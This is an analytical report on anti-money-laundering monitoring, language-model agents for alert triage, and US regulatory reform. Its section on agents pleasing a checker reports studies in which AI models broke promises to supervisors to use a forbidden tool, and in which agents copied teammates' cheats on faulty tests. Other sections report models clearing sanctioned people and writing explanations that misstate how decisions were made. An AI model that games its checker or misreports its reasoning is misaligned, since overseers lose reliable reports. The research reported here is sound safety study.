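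These percentages may not measure the same thing. The 95 per cent is normally the share of alerts that are false, but a false-positive rate in statistics is the share of innocent customers that a model flags. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers. A model that flags 900 of the launderers and 3 per cent of everyone else raises about 30,900 alerts, 97 per cent of them false. Its makers could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, although its share of false alerts is no improvement on 95 per cent.

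Even when the definitions match, the reviewer who decides whether to file a report usually also decides whether the alert counts as false. A bank can therefore reduce its false positives by filing more reports. If it raises 10,000 alerts and reports 500, its false-positive share is 95 per cent. If nervous reviewers also report 1,500 innocent customers, the share falls to 80 per cent. A reviewer who can see the model's score may also close an alert because the score is low, and the bank will record that the model was right.

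Few false positives can also mean that a system finds very little. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested several models on artificial data in which about one transaction in a thousand was laundering. With the alert threshold set to keep false alarms rare, one model raised 72 alerts among 1.43 million transactions, and 64 were correct, so only 11 per cent were false. But if laundering was as common in the test period as in the data as a whole, about 1,400 of these transactions were laundering, and the model missed more than 95 per cent of them.

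Nahimana and Gaba could count the correct alerts because the data were artificial. A bank with the same 72 alerts would see a very efficient system and have no list of the transactions it missed. Jullum and colleagues at least specified what share of the bank's reports their model would keep when it reduced the workload, which a false-positive figure alone does not show. To learn what share of the launderers the model would catch, the bank would need people to investigate a sample of customers without knowing their scores or whether the bank had reported them.

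## Language-model agents that investigate alerts and draft reports

Models score transactions, and people investigate the resulting alerts. Banks have begun to give part of the investigation to language-model agents. A language model is a program that reads and writes text, and an agent can also search records and choose what to look up next.

If the restaurant owner's deposits raise an alert, an agent can collect the account history and customer file, summarise them, recommend closing or reporting the alert, and draft the narrative. Most products cover only some of these steps. Abrigo, a software company, gives F&M Bank in Ohio an AI-written starting narrative for every alert. FIS, a banking software company, is building an agent with Anthropic that compiles the evidence when an investigation opens, according to A-Team Insight. *FIS and Anthropic launch AI agent to automate AML investigations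 at banks* reports that BMO and Amalgamated Bank were testing it before a release planned for the second half of 2026. A person makes the decision in both products.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design for drafting reports. Separate agents plan the work, identify the type of crime, gather outside intelligence and check the draft against the rules.

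### Time saved and crime found

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses one agent for sanctions alerts and another for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by Nasdaq Verafin, which sells the agents, reports that they halved the time spent on this work. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, Crosman (2026) reports the bank as saying that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts.

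These results measure only time. An investigator with twice as much time per alert might catch more launderers, or the bank might clear alerts twice as fast. Verafin says the agents free investigators for more valuable analysis, but gives no figures on what that analysis found.

FNBO also uses software that summarises phone calls for its fraud investigators. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* puts the time saved at 35 to 40 per cent, or about 13 minutes a call. Pindrop claims a 50 per cent increase in analysts' accuracy, the closest any of these companies comes to a result about crime. However, it does not define accuracy, and it credits the increase to signals such as voice-matching, not to the summaries. The claim concerns fraud, not money laundering.

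### Tests on artificial alerts

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested whether a language model could decide which alerts to dismiss, monitor or escalate. Their main dataset contains 20,000 artificial alerts generated from a statistical model of data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They also used simulated transactions with known laundering patterns.

The full system first retrieves evidence, such as the bank's policies, the customer's file, the transactions and similar past cases. The language model must cite evidence for each important claim, and software rejects citations to items that do not exist. The system then runs counterfactual checks, changing a fact or removing a piece of evidence to see whether the decision and explanation change accordingly. For example, if the model's stated reason for escalating the restaurant owner is repeated deposits just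 under $10,000, removing those deposits should change its recommendation.

The table converts the published scores into results for every 100 suspicious alerts.

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Other alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 355 |
| Decision-tree model | 66 | 91 |
| Network model | 71 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
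| The same with counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 |

The language model alone did worse than both conventional machine-learning models, and only about 62 per cent of its citations referred to real items. Retrieval raised that share to 96 per cent, and the checks raised it to 98. The full system escalated far fewer innocent customers than the rules did, but it missed slightly more of the suspicious alerts.

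There are reasons to be cautious about the modest improvement over the network model. Torres and colleagues give no margins of error and do not name the language models, saying only that they tried a large one and a smaller one. The software that validates the counterfactuals may be a model trained on the labels, so part of the gain could come from that software. In a real bank, the retrieved past cases would also carry the reviewers' habits into the new decision. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, which would have been useful because the specialists tested by Ogbeide and colleagues did no better than chance on difficult cases.

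### Sanctions alerts with a known answer

Sanctions alerts allow a cleaner test, because the customer either is or is not the person on the list. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests whether three models that a bank can run on its own computers could clear such alerts safely. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 artificial customers, of whom 1,200 were people on the British or EU lists, many with altered spellings or slightly wrong dates of birth. The written policy allowed a model to clear an alert only if there was clear evidence that the customer was somebody else.

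A simple rule that cleared only customers with conflicting dates of birth sent 24.4 innocent people per 1,000 customers to a senior investigator. The language models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. They did better mainly because they could distinguish between similar surnames.

The models also cleared about 2 per cent of the listed people who had raised an alert. Huyut had decided in advance to count a model as safe if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points above the rule's, and all three passed. Huyut then found that 21 of the listed customers had dates of birth that conflicted with the list, so the policy required clearing them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models each missed between 17 and 24 people out of 1,097, and no model passed.

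One model assessed the name and date correctly in 17 of its 24 misses but still cleared the customer. A quality checker who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Huyut therefore recommends leaving the date comparison to a fixed rule and having people review a sample of the alerts the model clears. These mistakes are the opposite of defensive filing, so a language model does not automatically prefer the cautious decision.

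### Explanations and incomplete investigations

A model's explanation can also misrepresent how the system reached its decision. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a system for Bitcoin transactions in which a language model judges each case after other models have scored it. A fixed rule based on one of those scores accounted for about 94 per cent of the system's flags, so the written justification could describe a decision the language model had not made.

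Chaughule and colleagues also gave the language model the same evidence with either a high or a low risk score. When they paired clear evidence with a misleading score, the small model used in the system followed the score 96 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a larger model. The system's instructions required both models to match their verdict to the score, which partly explains these results.

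In another test, Chaughule and colleagues replaced the relevant legal clauses with irrelevant ones. The small model still flagged 90 per cent of the cases that broke the rules. In 50 of its 123 flags, it quoted an irrelevant clause word for word, and the citation checker accepted the quotations because the text was real. Torres and colleagues also measured whether the cited evidence contained the facts claimed, but their citation scores have the same limitation. The four models that Chaughule and colleagues tested are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

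*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 24 real cryptocurrency cases. The agent started from a few known transfers and had to find the others connected with the case. On average, 81 per cent of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, and it found 60 per cent of the case's transfers.

In the three largest cases, the agent found fewer than 2 per cent of the transfers. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, it submitted 2,085 transfers, of which 94 per cent were correct, but the case involved nearly 200,000. A checker who looked only at the submission would have rated it highly. Fu and colleagues limited each investigation to 50 rounds of queries, so the agent might have found many more with a higher limit. It was also given the information that a crime had taken place, which a bank reviewing an alert does not have.

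### The prospect of an examination

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models report more customers when told that an examiner will review the decision. Two studies of related questions suggest the test is worth doing.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check other models' work on 19 compliance tasks. The models caught nearly all the errors however detailed the record of the work was, but more detailed records made some of them reject more correct work. Something other than the evidence can therefore make a model more likely to raise an alarm without making it better at finding problems, and defensive filing would produce the same pattern.

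The other study, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), asked models to report which factors had influenced their answers. The models left out more of the factors that mattered when the chance of an audit depended on what they disclosed than when it did not. The study treats these results as indicating the direction of the effect, not its size.

A direct test for defensive filing would give a model the same alerts, with known answers, under three sets of instructions. The first would not mention an examiner, the second would state that an examiner will review every closed alert, and the third would add that the examiner will also criticise unnecessary reports. If the model reported many more innocent customers under the second set than under the first, but hardly any more launderers, that would be good evidence of defensive filing. If the extra reports were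 mainly about launderers, the warning would have made the model more careful.

### More reports or better ones

Butler predicts that agents will greatly increase filings over the next two to four years. A small team that handles a few cases a week could handle dozens, and its bank would still prefer to file when in doubt. Jim Richards, formerly of Wells Fargo, also expects more reports but not necessarily better ones. The opposing view is that agents will give better evidence to reviewers, who will then close more innocent alerts and write clearer reports on the rest. FIS and Anthropic designed their agent to do this, but they have not published results showing that it does.

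The number of reports depends on how many alerts a bank reviews and how many of those it reports, and agents could change both. A bank like U.S. Bank, which capped its alerts because it had too few investigators, could use agents to review the alerts it had been suppressing. It would then file more reports, many of them justified, so an increase in filings alone would not show that Butler is right about quality.

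At a bank that already reviews every alert, the effect of agents depends on how they change the decision to file. Cheaper drafting removes one of the few costs of an unnecessary report, and in Takáts's model this can make selective reporting impossible. But agents also make it cheaper to document why the bank closed an alert. Examiners look mainly at how the bank makes decisions, so a thorough record of why the restaurant owner's deposits were innocent might protect the bank about as well as a report would.

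Butler's prediction of more reports is more convincing than her prediction of worse ones, because agents do not remove banks' incentive to over-report. The quality of the additional reports will depend on where they come from. Butler describes monthly filings in 2025 as steady, so the predicted surge had not begun by then.

### Agents that learn to please a checker

A bank might score its agent on how often quality checkers agree with its decisions. Two recent studies of AI models outside banking give some reason to worry about this measure.

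Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. To test whether the models had learned to do what the grader rewards even when their developers want something else, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish the task.

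The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

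Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to cheat. When a team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but about a third of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

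Either finding would apply to an alert reviewer only if the checkers favoured some decisions for reasons other than the evidence. If they judged both reports and closures accurately, an agent could raise its score only by making better decisions. But suppose that on doubtful alerts they accept 95 per cent of reports and 80 per cent of closures, because nobody blames them for an unnecessary report. An agent could then raise its score by reporting every doubtful customer.

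A language-model checker may be biased towards accepting other agents' suspicions. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model auditing a chain of Claude agents blamed somebody in 62.6 per cent of faultless cases in which an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4 per cent of cases with a real defect. An agent that raised needless suspicions would often get such a checker to agree.

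The score would also have to influence the agent, which could happen through further training or because staff keep choosing the version or instructions with the highest agreement. Choosing this way could produce defensive filing even if the agent had no idea what the checkers wanted. For the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues measured, the agent would need a belief about what the checkers reward and would have to act on it against its instructions, despite the safety training that released models receive.

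Vaid's result would apply only if agents could see each other's accepted work, as they might in a system that retrieves similar past cases, and if a shortcut could pass the check when honest work fails. Ordinary alert review usually does not meet the second condition, because an honest decision to close an alert can pass. It would be closer to Vaid's experiment if the checklist required a documented source of funds for every closed alert. An agent with no such document for the restaurant owner could then pass only by inventing an explanation or by filing a report it had assessed as unjustified.

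## Rule changes intended to reward results over paperwork

If a checklist requires banks to give a written reason for every alert they close but accepts any report they file, it pushes them to report doubtful cases. In October 2025 American regulators told banks that the law does not require a written reason for closing an alert, and in April 2026 FinCEN proposed a much broader change in how supervisors judge banks. Officials present both as a move from paperwork to results. But banks will work towards whatever supervisors look at next, and that could be just as easy to game.

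### The October 2025 guidance

FinCEN and four federal supervisors jointly issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The guidance corrects some common misconceptions about what the law requires but does not change the law.

One belief was that cash just under $10,000 calls for a report. According to the news site PYMNTS, many firms used to file one whenever a customer's cash transactions added up to more than $10,000. The regulators replied that such amounts do not require a report unless the bank has some reason to suspect the customer of avoiding a currency transaction report. The restaurant owner's two deposits alone would not require a report, but they would if the owner had also asked the teller how to stay under the limit.

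Banks must still be able to detect structuring, but the guidance could give them a reason to weaken their detection. Suppose a rule for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 raises 1,000 alerts a month, and staff used to report 400 of them. If they now report only the 150 with another sign of evasion, the rule's conversion rate drops from 40 to 15 per cent. A manager judged on that rate will want to narrow the rule or switch it off, and the bank would then lose the 150 good reports as well.

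In 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. This gradually turned into an expectation that banks would separately review every customer they had reported. The regulators now say that ordinary monitoring is enough if the bank has designed it reasonably. If Butler is right that continuing reports make up about 15 per cent of filings, banks could file up to 700,000 fewer reports a year. That would help customers at banks that close accounts after a fixed number of reports.

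Dropping the separate review would be dangerous at a bank like U.S. Bank, whose system raised no new alerts on an account for 90 days after a rule had flagged it. During that time, nobody would have been watching the customers the bank had just reported.

The regulators also said that banks need not record why they decided against filing. If a bank does keep a record, a short statement will usually do. This removes work that banks do only when they close an alert without filing. In the worked example of Takáts's model, filing costs 1 and the bank reports selectively at fines between 1,211 and 4,100. If explaining each closed alert costs 0.4, the range shrinks to about 1,393–2,460. A bank facing a fine of 3,000 would then report everyone, but would return to selective reporting if it no longer had to write explanations.

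However, the record also protects the bank if an examiner asks about a missed launderer, so cautious banks will probably keep writing notes. At first they also had reason to wait because the examination manual did not yet reflect the guidance, as KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting* pointed out. The manual now reflects the guidance on this point.

Fewer records would also make neglect harder to detect. A closed alert with no explanation looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or ten seconds. At ING, prosecutors could at least see how little work staff had done on the supposed underwear company. Language-model agents can also draft records with little effort, which weakens the case for dropping them.

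A later clarification may do more to improve reports. In September 2026 the same agencies confirmed that a bank may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of their money, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists, according to Morrison Foerster. A reviewer who is unsure about the restaurant can ask the owner, who may have a catering contract to show.

### Filings since the guidance

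It is too early to tell whether banks are filing less. FinCEN's fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before the guidance came out. Calendar year 2025 includes the 12 weeks after it, and banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million reports that year, up 7.7 per cent, according to Forvis Mazars. But a 10 per cent drop in filings from the day of the guidance would have lowered the year's total by only about 2 per cent.

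The first full fiscal year under the guidance ended in September 2026. FinCEN released its previous annual review in April, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), so the next may not appear until spring 2027. The choice of series will matter then because, if the smaller published total leaves out continuing reports, as Butler argues, it could keep rising while hundreds of thousands of follow-up reports disappear.

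The number of reports that mention structuring would be a better indicator. A drop would show that banks had responded. To find out whether the reports they stopped filing were the useless ones, FinCEN would have to check whether investigators had used similar reports in the past.

### Design and operation in the April 2026 proposal

FinCEN proposed new rules for the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks and ten other types of financial firm must run. A programme consists of the firm's policies and controls, staff training, independent testing, and an officer in charge. FinCEN would consider a programme effective if the firm has designed it properly and operates it "in all material respects".

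The distinction between a programme's design and its operation matters most for banks. Supervisors could still act against any bank with a badly designed programme. If the design were sound, they could take significant action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Criminal liability would not change.

The proposal was still not final in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank supervisors in April but proposed matching rules in July. FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, according to K2 Integrity (2026), so banks have until at least late 2027.

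French Hill and Warren Davidson, writing to FinCEN for the House Financial Services Committee (2026), make the case for the change. They argue that penalties for failures of little interest to law enforcement make banks spend their compliance budgets on avoiding liability. Critics often make this argument, and the testimony about defensive filing supports it. Hill and Davidson's evidence of waste is weaker, because it relies partly on the Bank Policy Institute's 4 per cent figure, which understates law enforcement's use of banks' reports.

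In *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), Transparency International U.S. supports the aim but fears that the higher bar will protect banks that have good documents but bad practice. It points out that banks often miss corrupt money because staff close alerts too quickly or leave risk ratings out of date, and rarely because they lack a policy. It wants FinCEN to state that a failure can be significant even if it affects only one part of the bank, such as private banking.

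The worst cases of recent years would probably still count as serious failures. FinCEN's examples of serious operating failures include monitoring systems that miss large volumes or whole types of transactions, as TD Bank's did, and warnings that a bank ignores because it has too few staff, as U.S. Bank did. FinCEN also writes that it does not want "paper programs". A bank would fail on design if its own tests showed that a type of customer was high-risk but it kept treating that type as low-risk.

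Examiners would compare a bank's conduct with its own written programme, so a bank could reduce its risk of failing by promising less. If one bank commits to reviewing alerts within ten days and another allows 30, taking 20 days would be a failure only at the first. The requirement for a reasonable design limits this, but it leaves a wide range of acceptable promises, and banks' lawyers will presumably advise them to promise close to the minimum.

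### Moving resources to higher risks

FinCEN wants banks to put more effort into high-risk customers and less into the rest, without fear of criticism for doing less. That is sensible, because staff who review a pensioner's grocery payments have less time to investigate shell companies. Examiners would check that the bank allocates resources according to its own risk assessment, but would not second-guess reasonable conclusions about particular risks.

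This gives banks an incentive to optimise the risk assessment itself. Suppose a bank rates 2,000 customers as high-risk and each needs five hours of review a year, but its staff have only 6,000 hours. It can hire people to cover the other 4,000 hours, or find reasons to move 800 customers to a lower category. After the move, resources match the assessment and there is no backlog. U.S. Bank capped its alerts to get the same result, but changing risk ratings would be much easier to defend.

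FinCEN's main safeguard is that examiners would ask whether the bank knew, or should have known, that it lacked the resources to run its programme. A bank that tests its lower-risk group and finds problems has to act on them, but if it tests less, it will know less, and examiners will find it hard to prove what it should have known without the missing tests. The safeguard therefore depends largely on the requirement for independent testing.

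The proposal would also restrain auditors. FinCEN wants them to use objective criteria and not substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's. Auditors do add to the paperwork when they demand another memo for every decision, but some challenges need no subjective judgement. For example, an auditor could have exposed U.S. Bank's pretext for ending its below-threshold tests just by counting how many customers had later crossed the threshold. The final rule would be safer if it stated that auditors may test a bank's factual claims.

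Banks would also have to consider a national list of priorities, such as corruption and fraud, when they assess their risks. When FinCEN made the proposal, the list was nearly five years old, although the law requires an update at least every four years. DLA Piper (2026) notes that supervisors would expect a bank to explain why each priority does or does not matter to its business. These explanations could easily become more paperwork. Small banks with simple businesses could keep theirs short, but large banks have strong reasons to write long ones.

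FinCEN also warns banks not to dismiss possible structuring as low-value without checking for a link to crimes such as drug trafficking. The advice is reasonable, but it is in tension with the October guidance. A nervous reviewer with the restaurant owner's file could read the guidance as permission to close the alert and the warning as a reason to report the activity.

### Credit for useful reports

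In 2020 FinCEN considered defining an effective programme as one that, among other things, gives the authorities highly useful information. The 2026 definition drops that condition. Instead, FinCEN's director would consider usefulness as one factor before punishing a bank or when reviewing another agency's plan to act. A bank's programme could therefore meet the legal definition of effective without ever having helped an investigator.

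Making usefulness part of the definition would have been difficult, because banks can game any simple measure of it. One bank might file 10,000 reports, of which 100 help an investigation, while another files 4,000, of which 90 help. Counting the useful reports favours the first bank and encourages all banks to file more, while measuring the proportion that are useful favours the second and encourages banks to hold back doubtful reports that might have mattered. A director who looks at both measures, and at the cases themselves, can do better than either formula, but banks will find that judgement harder to predict. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, asks whether the whole proposal would bring more uncertainty and supervisory discretion, as well as higher costs.

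The larger difficulty is that banks seldom learn which reports helped. Under the proposal, they may use any feedback they receive from investigators in their risk assessments. Transparency International U.S. wants FinCEN to commit to regular feedback, including on which kinds of reporting have helped. Existing statistics are too general to show this. The IRS searched the database in 94 per cent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, which shows that its agents rely on the data but gives banks no reason to change anything. Without better feedback, banks will probably collect what they can show: thank-you letters, subpoenas that followed a report, and records of attendance at information-sharing meetings.

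The best argument for giving FinCEN a larger role is that it is better placed than a bank examiner to judge how useful reports are, since it holds them and can ask the agencies that use them. Except in urgent cases, other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a significant action and consider its views, though they would not have to follow them. This requirement might restrain the examiners who, according to Fox, judged banks by how many reports their peers filed.

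FinCEN counts $10 billion in savings from deregulation among its achievements for fiscal 2025, according to Sidley. Savings are far easier to count than the laundering that banks miss because of deregulation, so FinCEN could make the same mistake as a bank that judges its software by the fall in alerts. Transparency International U.S. asks FinCEN to state that fewer alerts or reports do not by themselves show that a programme works. This would not burden honest banks, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out.

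Hill and Davidson want the final rule to cut volume directly by raising the dollar thresholds for reports. Firms filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025, and a higher threshold would remove many of them without requiring anyone's judgement. It would also change what counts as structuring. If the threshold were $30,000, for example, the restaurant owner would have had no report to avoid. The authorities still want bulk reports in some places. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order requiring money services businesses in parts of the south-western border region to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

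### AI tools and model risk

The director would also count innovative work with "demonstrable outputs", including effective use of AI, in a bank's favour. FinCEN says that responsible experiments with new technology would not in themselves increase a bank's risk of enforcement. Banks have had reason to worry about this because a new system may reveal launderers the old one missed.

The weak point of these changes is what counts as an output. The easiest results to demonstrate are fewer alerts, faster reviews and lower costs, which are also what software companies advertise. Transparency International U.S. therefore wants banks to show that a new tool preserves or improves their ability to detect and report suspicious activity. Hill and Davidson are more worried that supervisors make banks run the old process alongside the new one, which removes the savings. Transparency International U.S.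 partly agrees, since it would not require parallel systems for tools that a bank has properly tested.

A short parallel run is still often worth its cost. If a bank keeps its old rules running beside a new model for three months, staff can investigate a sample of the customers whom only one of the two flagged, which they could not do if the bank switched immediately.

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC on model risk, the harm that follows when a firm relies on a faulty model, raises a similar problem. It covers bank models in general, and in the April proposal FinCEN shared banks' concern that it may be too burdensome and a poor fit for systems that look for illicit finance. FinCEN promised to work with the other agencies on this.

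The complaint has some merit. A bank can check a credit model against the borrowers who later default, but it has no comparable list of launderers. Validation can then be reduced to checking that the documents are complete, or that the model agrees with past reports. Agents that choose their own searches are even harder to validate, because two runs on the same alert may follow different paths. However, these problems call for a different kind of test, because a bank that dropped validation would know even less about what its system misses.

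### Europe, Britain and the international standard

The Financial Action Task Force already judges countries, rather than banks, on results. Its assessors rate each country on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities make proper use of financial intelligence, and they rely heavily on statistics and sample cases. A government that wants a better rating therefore has a reason to collect evidence that its agencies use this intelligence, which American agencies long failed to do. It can also press banks to file more reports, because reports are easy to count.

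Under a regulation adopted in 2024, the European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will directly supervise up to 40 large cross-border firms from 2028, in place of national supervisors. This should make it harder for launderers to exploit the weakest national supervisor. The authority will choose the firms largely by residual risk, the risk that remains after allowing for the quality of a firm's controls. A bank that would rather keep its national supervisor will therefore have a reason to make its controls look strong in the data it submits.

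British reforms have been more modest. In 2025 the government allowed banks to process payments below £3,000 on a suspect's account without first asking the National Crime Agency for consent. The previous threshold was £1,000. The change reduces requests about small sums, but banks must still report their suspicions, so they still have an incentive to file defensively. The government also decided to move anti-money-laundering supervision of lawyers and accountants to the Financial Conduct Authority. A single supervisor could compare firms more consistently, but if it compares them by the number of reports they file, it will recreate the problem that Fox described in 2004.

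## Setting and auditing the objective of a monitoring system

A supervisor who ranks banks by the number of reports they file judges them on one quantity, although the law has several aims. A bank that tunes its software only to cut alerts makes the same mistake. Both could avoid it by listing every harm and expense they want the system to limit, and measuring each in ways that the people who run the system cannot easily influence.

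### An objective with four costs

Over a year, a bank fails to report some launderers (M), files some useless reports (U), wrongly refuses or removes some honest customers (X) and spends hours on reviews (T). Its objective is to make the weighted total as small as possible:

Loss = w₁M + w₂U + w₃X + w₄T

Each weight is the price of one unit of that cost. Suppose a missed launderer costs society $50,000, a useless report $500, a wrongly excluded customer $5,000 and an hour of review $60. An invented bank can choose between five policies:

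| Policy | Missed launderers | Useless reports | Wrongly excluded customers | Review hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate thresholds, each case on its merits | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 20,000 | $6.95m |
| Cap on alerts | 180 | 400 | 20 | 5,000 | $9.60m |
| Report whenever in doubt | 95 | 8,000 | 50 | 14,000 | $9.84m |
| Drop whole groups of customers | 60 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | $13.85m |
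| Alert on almost everything | 80 | 1,000 | 50 | 100,000 | $10.75m |

The moderate policy has the lowest loss. If the bank gives any one of the costs no weight, however, a different policy comes out best:

| Cost with no weight | Best policy | Its loss | Loss of the moderate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed launderers | Cap on alerts | $0.60m | $1.95m |
| Useless reports | Report whenever in doubt | $5.84m | $6.45m |
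| Wrongly excluded customers | Drop whole groups | $3.85m | $6.70m |
| Review hours | Alert on almost everything | $4.75m | $5.75m |

U.S. Bank and ING capped their alerts, and the bank in Takáts's model reports everyone because needless reports cost it so little. An objective that ignores excluded customers leads to de-risking, and one that ignores review time would in practice produce a backlog like Cash App's, because no bank has unlimited staff.

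A bank should not choose the weights alone, because it pays for review time while most of the other costs fall on outsiders. Nobody knows the right price for a missed launderer, but writing one down makes the argument more honest. In this example, the alert cap beats the moderate policy only if a missed launderer costs society less than about $16,900, so a manager who wants the cap would have to defend a figure that low. The supervisor also has to decide which banks' misses to count. When a bank drops whole groups of customers, it misses fewer launderers partly because launderers in those groups have moved to another bank.

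The weights also show where to put the alert threshold. Suppose reviewing an alert takes two hours, and one in ten of the resulting reports concerns a real launderer. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as more than about 2.6 per cent of the additional alerts lead to a report. In the tests that U.S. Bank abandoned, the rate was at least 30 per cent.

Some developers set a fixed amount of review time instead of pricing it, as Goldar and colleagues did with cut-offs that the insurer considered realistic. A fixed budget is easier to agree on than a price per hour, but using one means accepting the current staffing level as correct, which was the problem at U.S. Bank.

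Banks' usual performance measures cover only part of this objective. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, lists the number of alerts, the false-positive rate and the share of alerts that lead to a report. None of these shows how many launderers the system missed. One bank in the review tracked how often its model wrongly closed an alert, which captures some of them. A model trained on past reports cannot estimate the rest, because its labels omit the same launderers, so M has to be estimated from separate audits.

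### Mapping what the system does not see

An audit of misses should start from the bank's ledgers, which include the payments that never reach the monitoring system. The auditor lists every product and payment type, with the number and value of its transactions each year, and compares those totals with what the monitoring system received. For each type, the auditor identifies the rules that apply and checks that a customer could trigger them. TD Bank would have failed the comparison of totals for domestic ACH payments and the check on whether customers could trigger the rules for Zelle.

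Many Hong Kong banks already do part of this. HKMA found that several regularly compared their detection rules with the risks of their products, and one included products it planned to launch that year. HKMA also rebuilt banks' rules from their written specifications, ran the rebuilt rules and compared the alerts with those from the banks' live systems. Most rules worked as intended. This test catches a wrong threshold or a mislabelled transaction code, but a badly designed rule will pass if the bank has implemented it as specified.

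Auditors need to repeat the mapping whenever the bank changes its systems. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from Britain's FCA, describes a wholesale bank where a failed data feed left some transactions unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring missed the fault, and staff found it only in a later internal review. Many of HKMA's banks regularly compared the data in the two systems, some daily, which should expose such a fault much sooner.

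A bank may have good reason to exclude some payments, such as wages, from monitoring, but it should record the reason, the value of the payments and the name of the person who decided. Auditors should still include the excluded payments in the population from which they draw their samples.

### Estimating misses from a random sample

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raised no alerts on 200,000 customers last quarter. An auditor picks 1,000 of them at random, and reviewers investigate each one as if the system had raised an alert. They conclude that four should have been reported. That is 0.4 per cent of the sample, so the bank probably missed about 800 reportable cases among the 200,000.

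Four is a small number, and another sample might have contained two or seven. The 95 per cent interval for the number of cases the bank missed runs from about 220 to 2,040. If the bank had missed 220, just 2.5 per cent of samples would contain four or more, and if it had missed 2,040, just 2.5 per cent would contain four or fewer.

| Sample size | Cases that deserved a report | Estimated total missed | 95% interval |
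|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 740 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 800 | 220 to 2,040 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 800 | 460 to 1,300 |

A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and quadrupling the sample only roughly halves the width of the interval.

Auditors can use their time better by sampling more heavily where they expect misses, as long as they sample every group and weight the results by group size. Suppose 10,000 of the customers were close to a threshold and 190,000 were not. The auditor checks 500 from each group and finds 20 reportable cases in the first and one in the second. The estimates are 400 and 380 cases, or 780 in total. Treating all 1,000 as a single random sample would give 4,200. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group, where the estimate of 380 rests on a single case, and ordinary below-threshold tests leave that group out.

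Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. Reviewers should receive the sampled cases mixed with real alerts, without knowing which are which, because someone who expects a case to be innocent will probably look less carefully. The auditor can also mix in 50 older cases that a panel agreed were reportable. If the reviewers recognise only 40 of these, they miss a fifth, and the estimate of 800 should rise to 1,000. Wrongly flagging innocent customers makes the estimate too high. If reviewers do this for one ordinary customer in a thousand, about one of the four cases they found would be a mistake, so a second person should check every positive finding.

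Banks can apply the same arithmetic to alerts that software closes. One bank in HKMA's review let a model close low-risk alerts automatically and had staff check a sample of the closed alerts.

### Planted cases and hidden test sets

Sampling works poorly when the crime is very rare or when reviewers do not recognise it. An auditor can then plant artificial cases with known answers. This is useful in sanctions screening, for example, where a firm that finds no true matches cannot tell from its own results whether it has no sanctioned customers or its filter is missing them. Of the firms that told the FCA they screened customers automatically or repeatedly, 95 per cent had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

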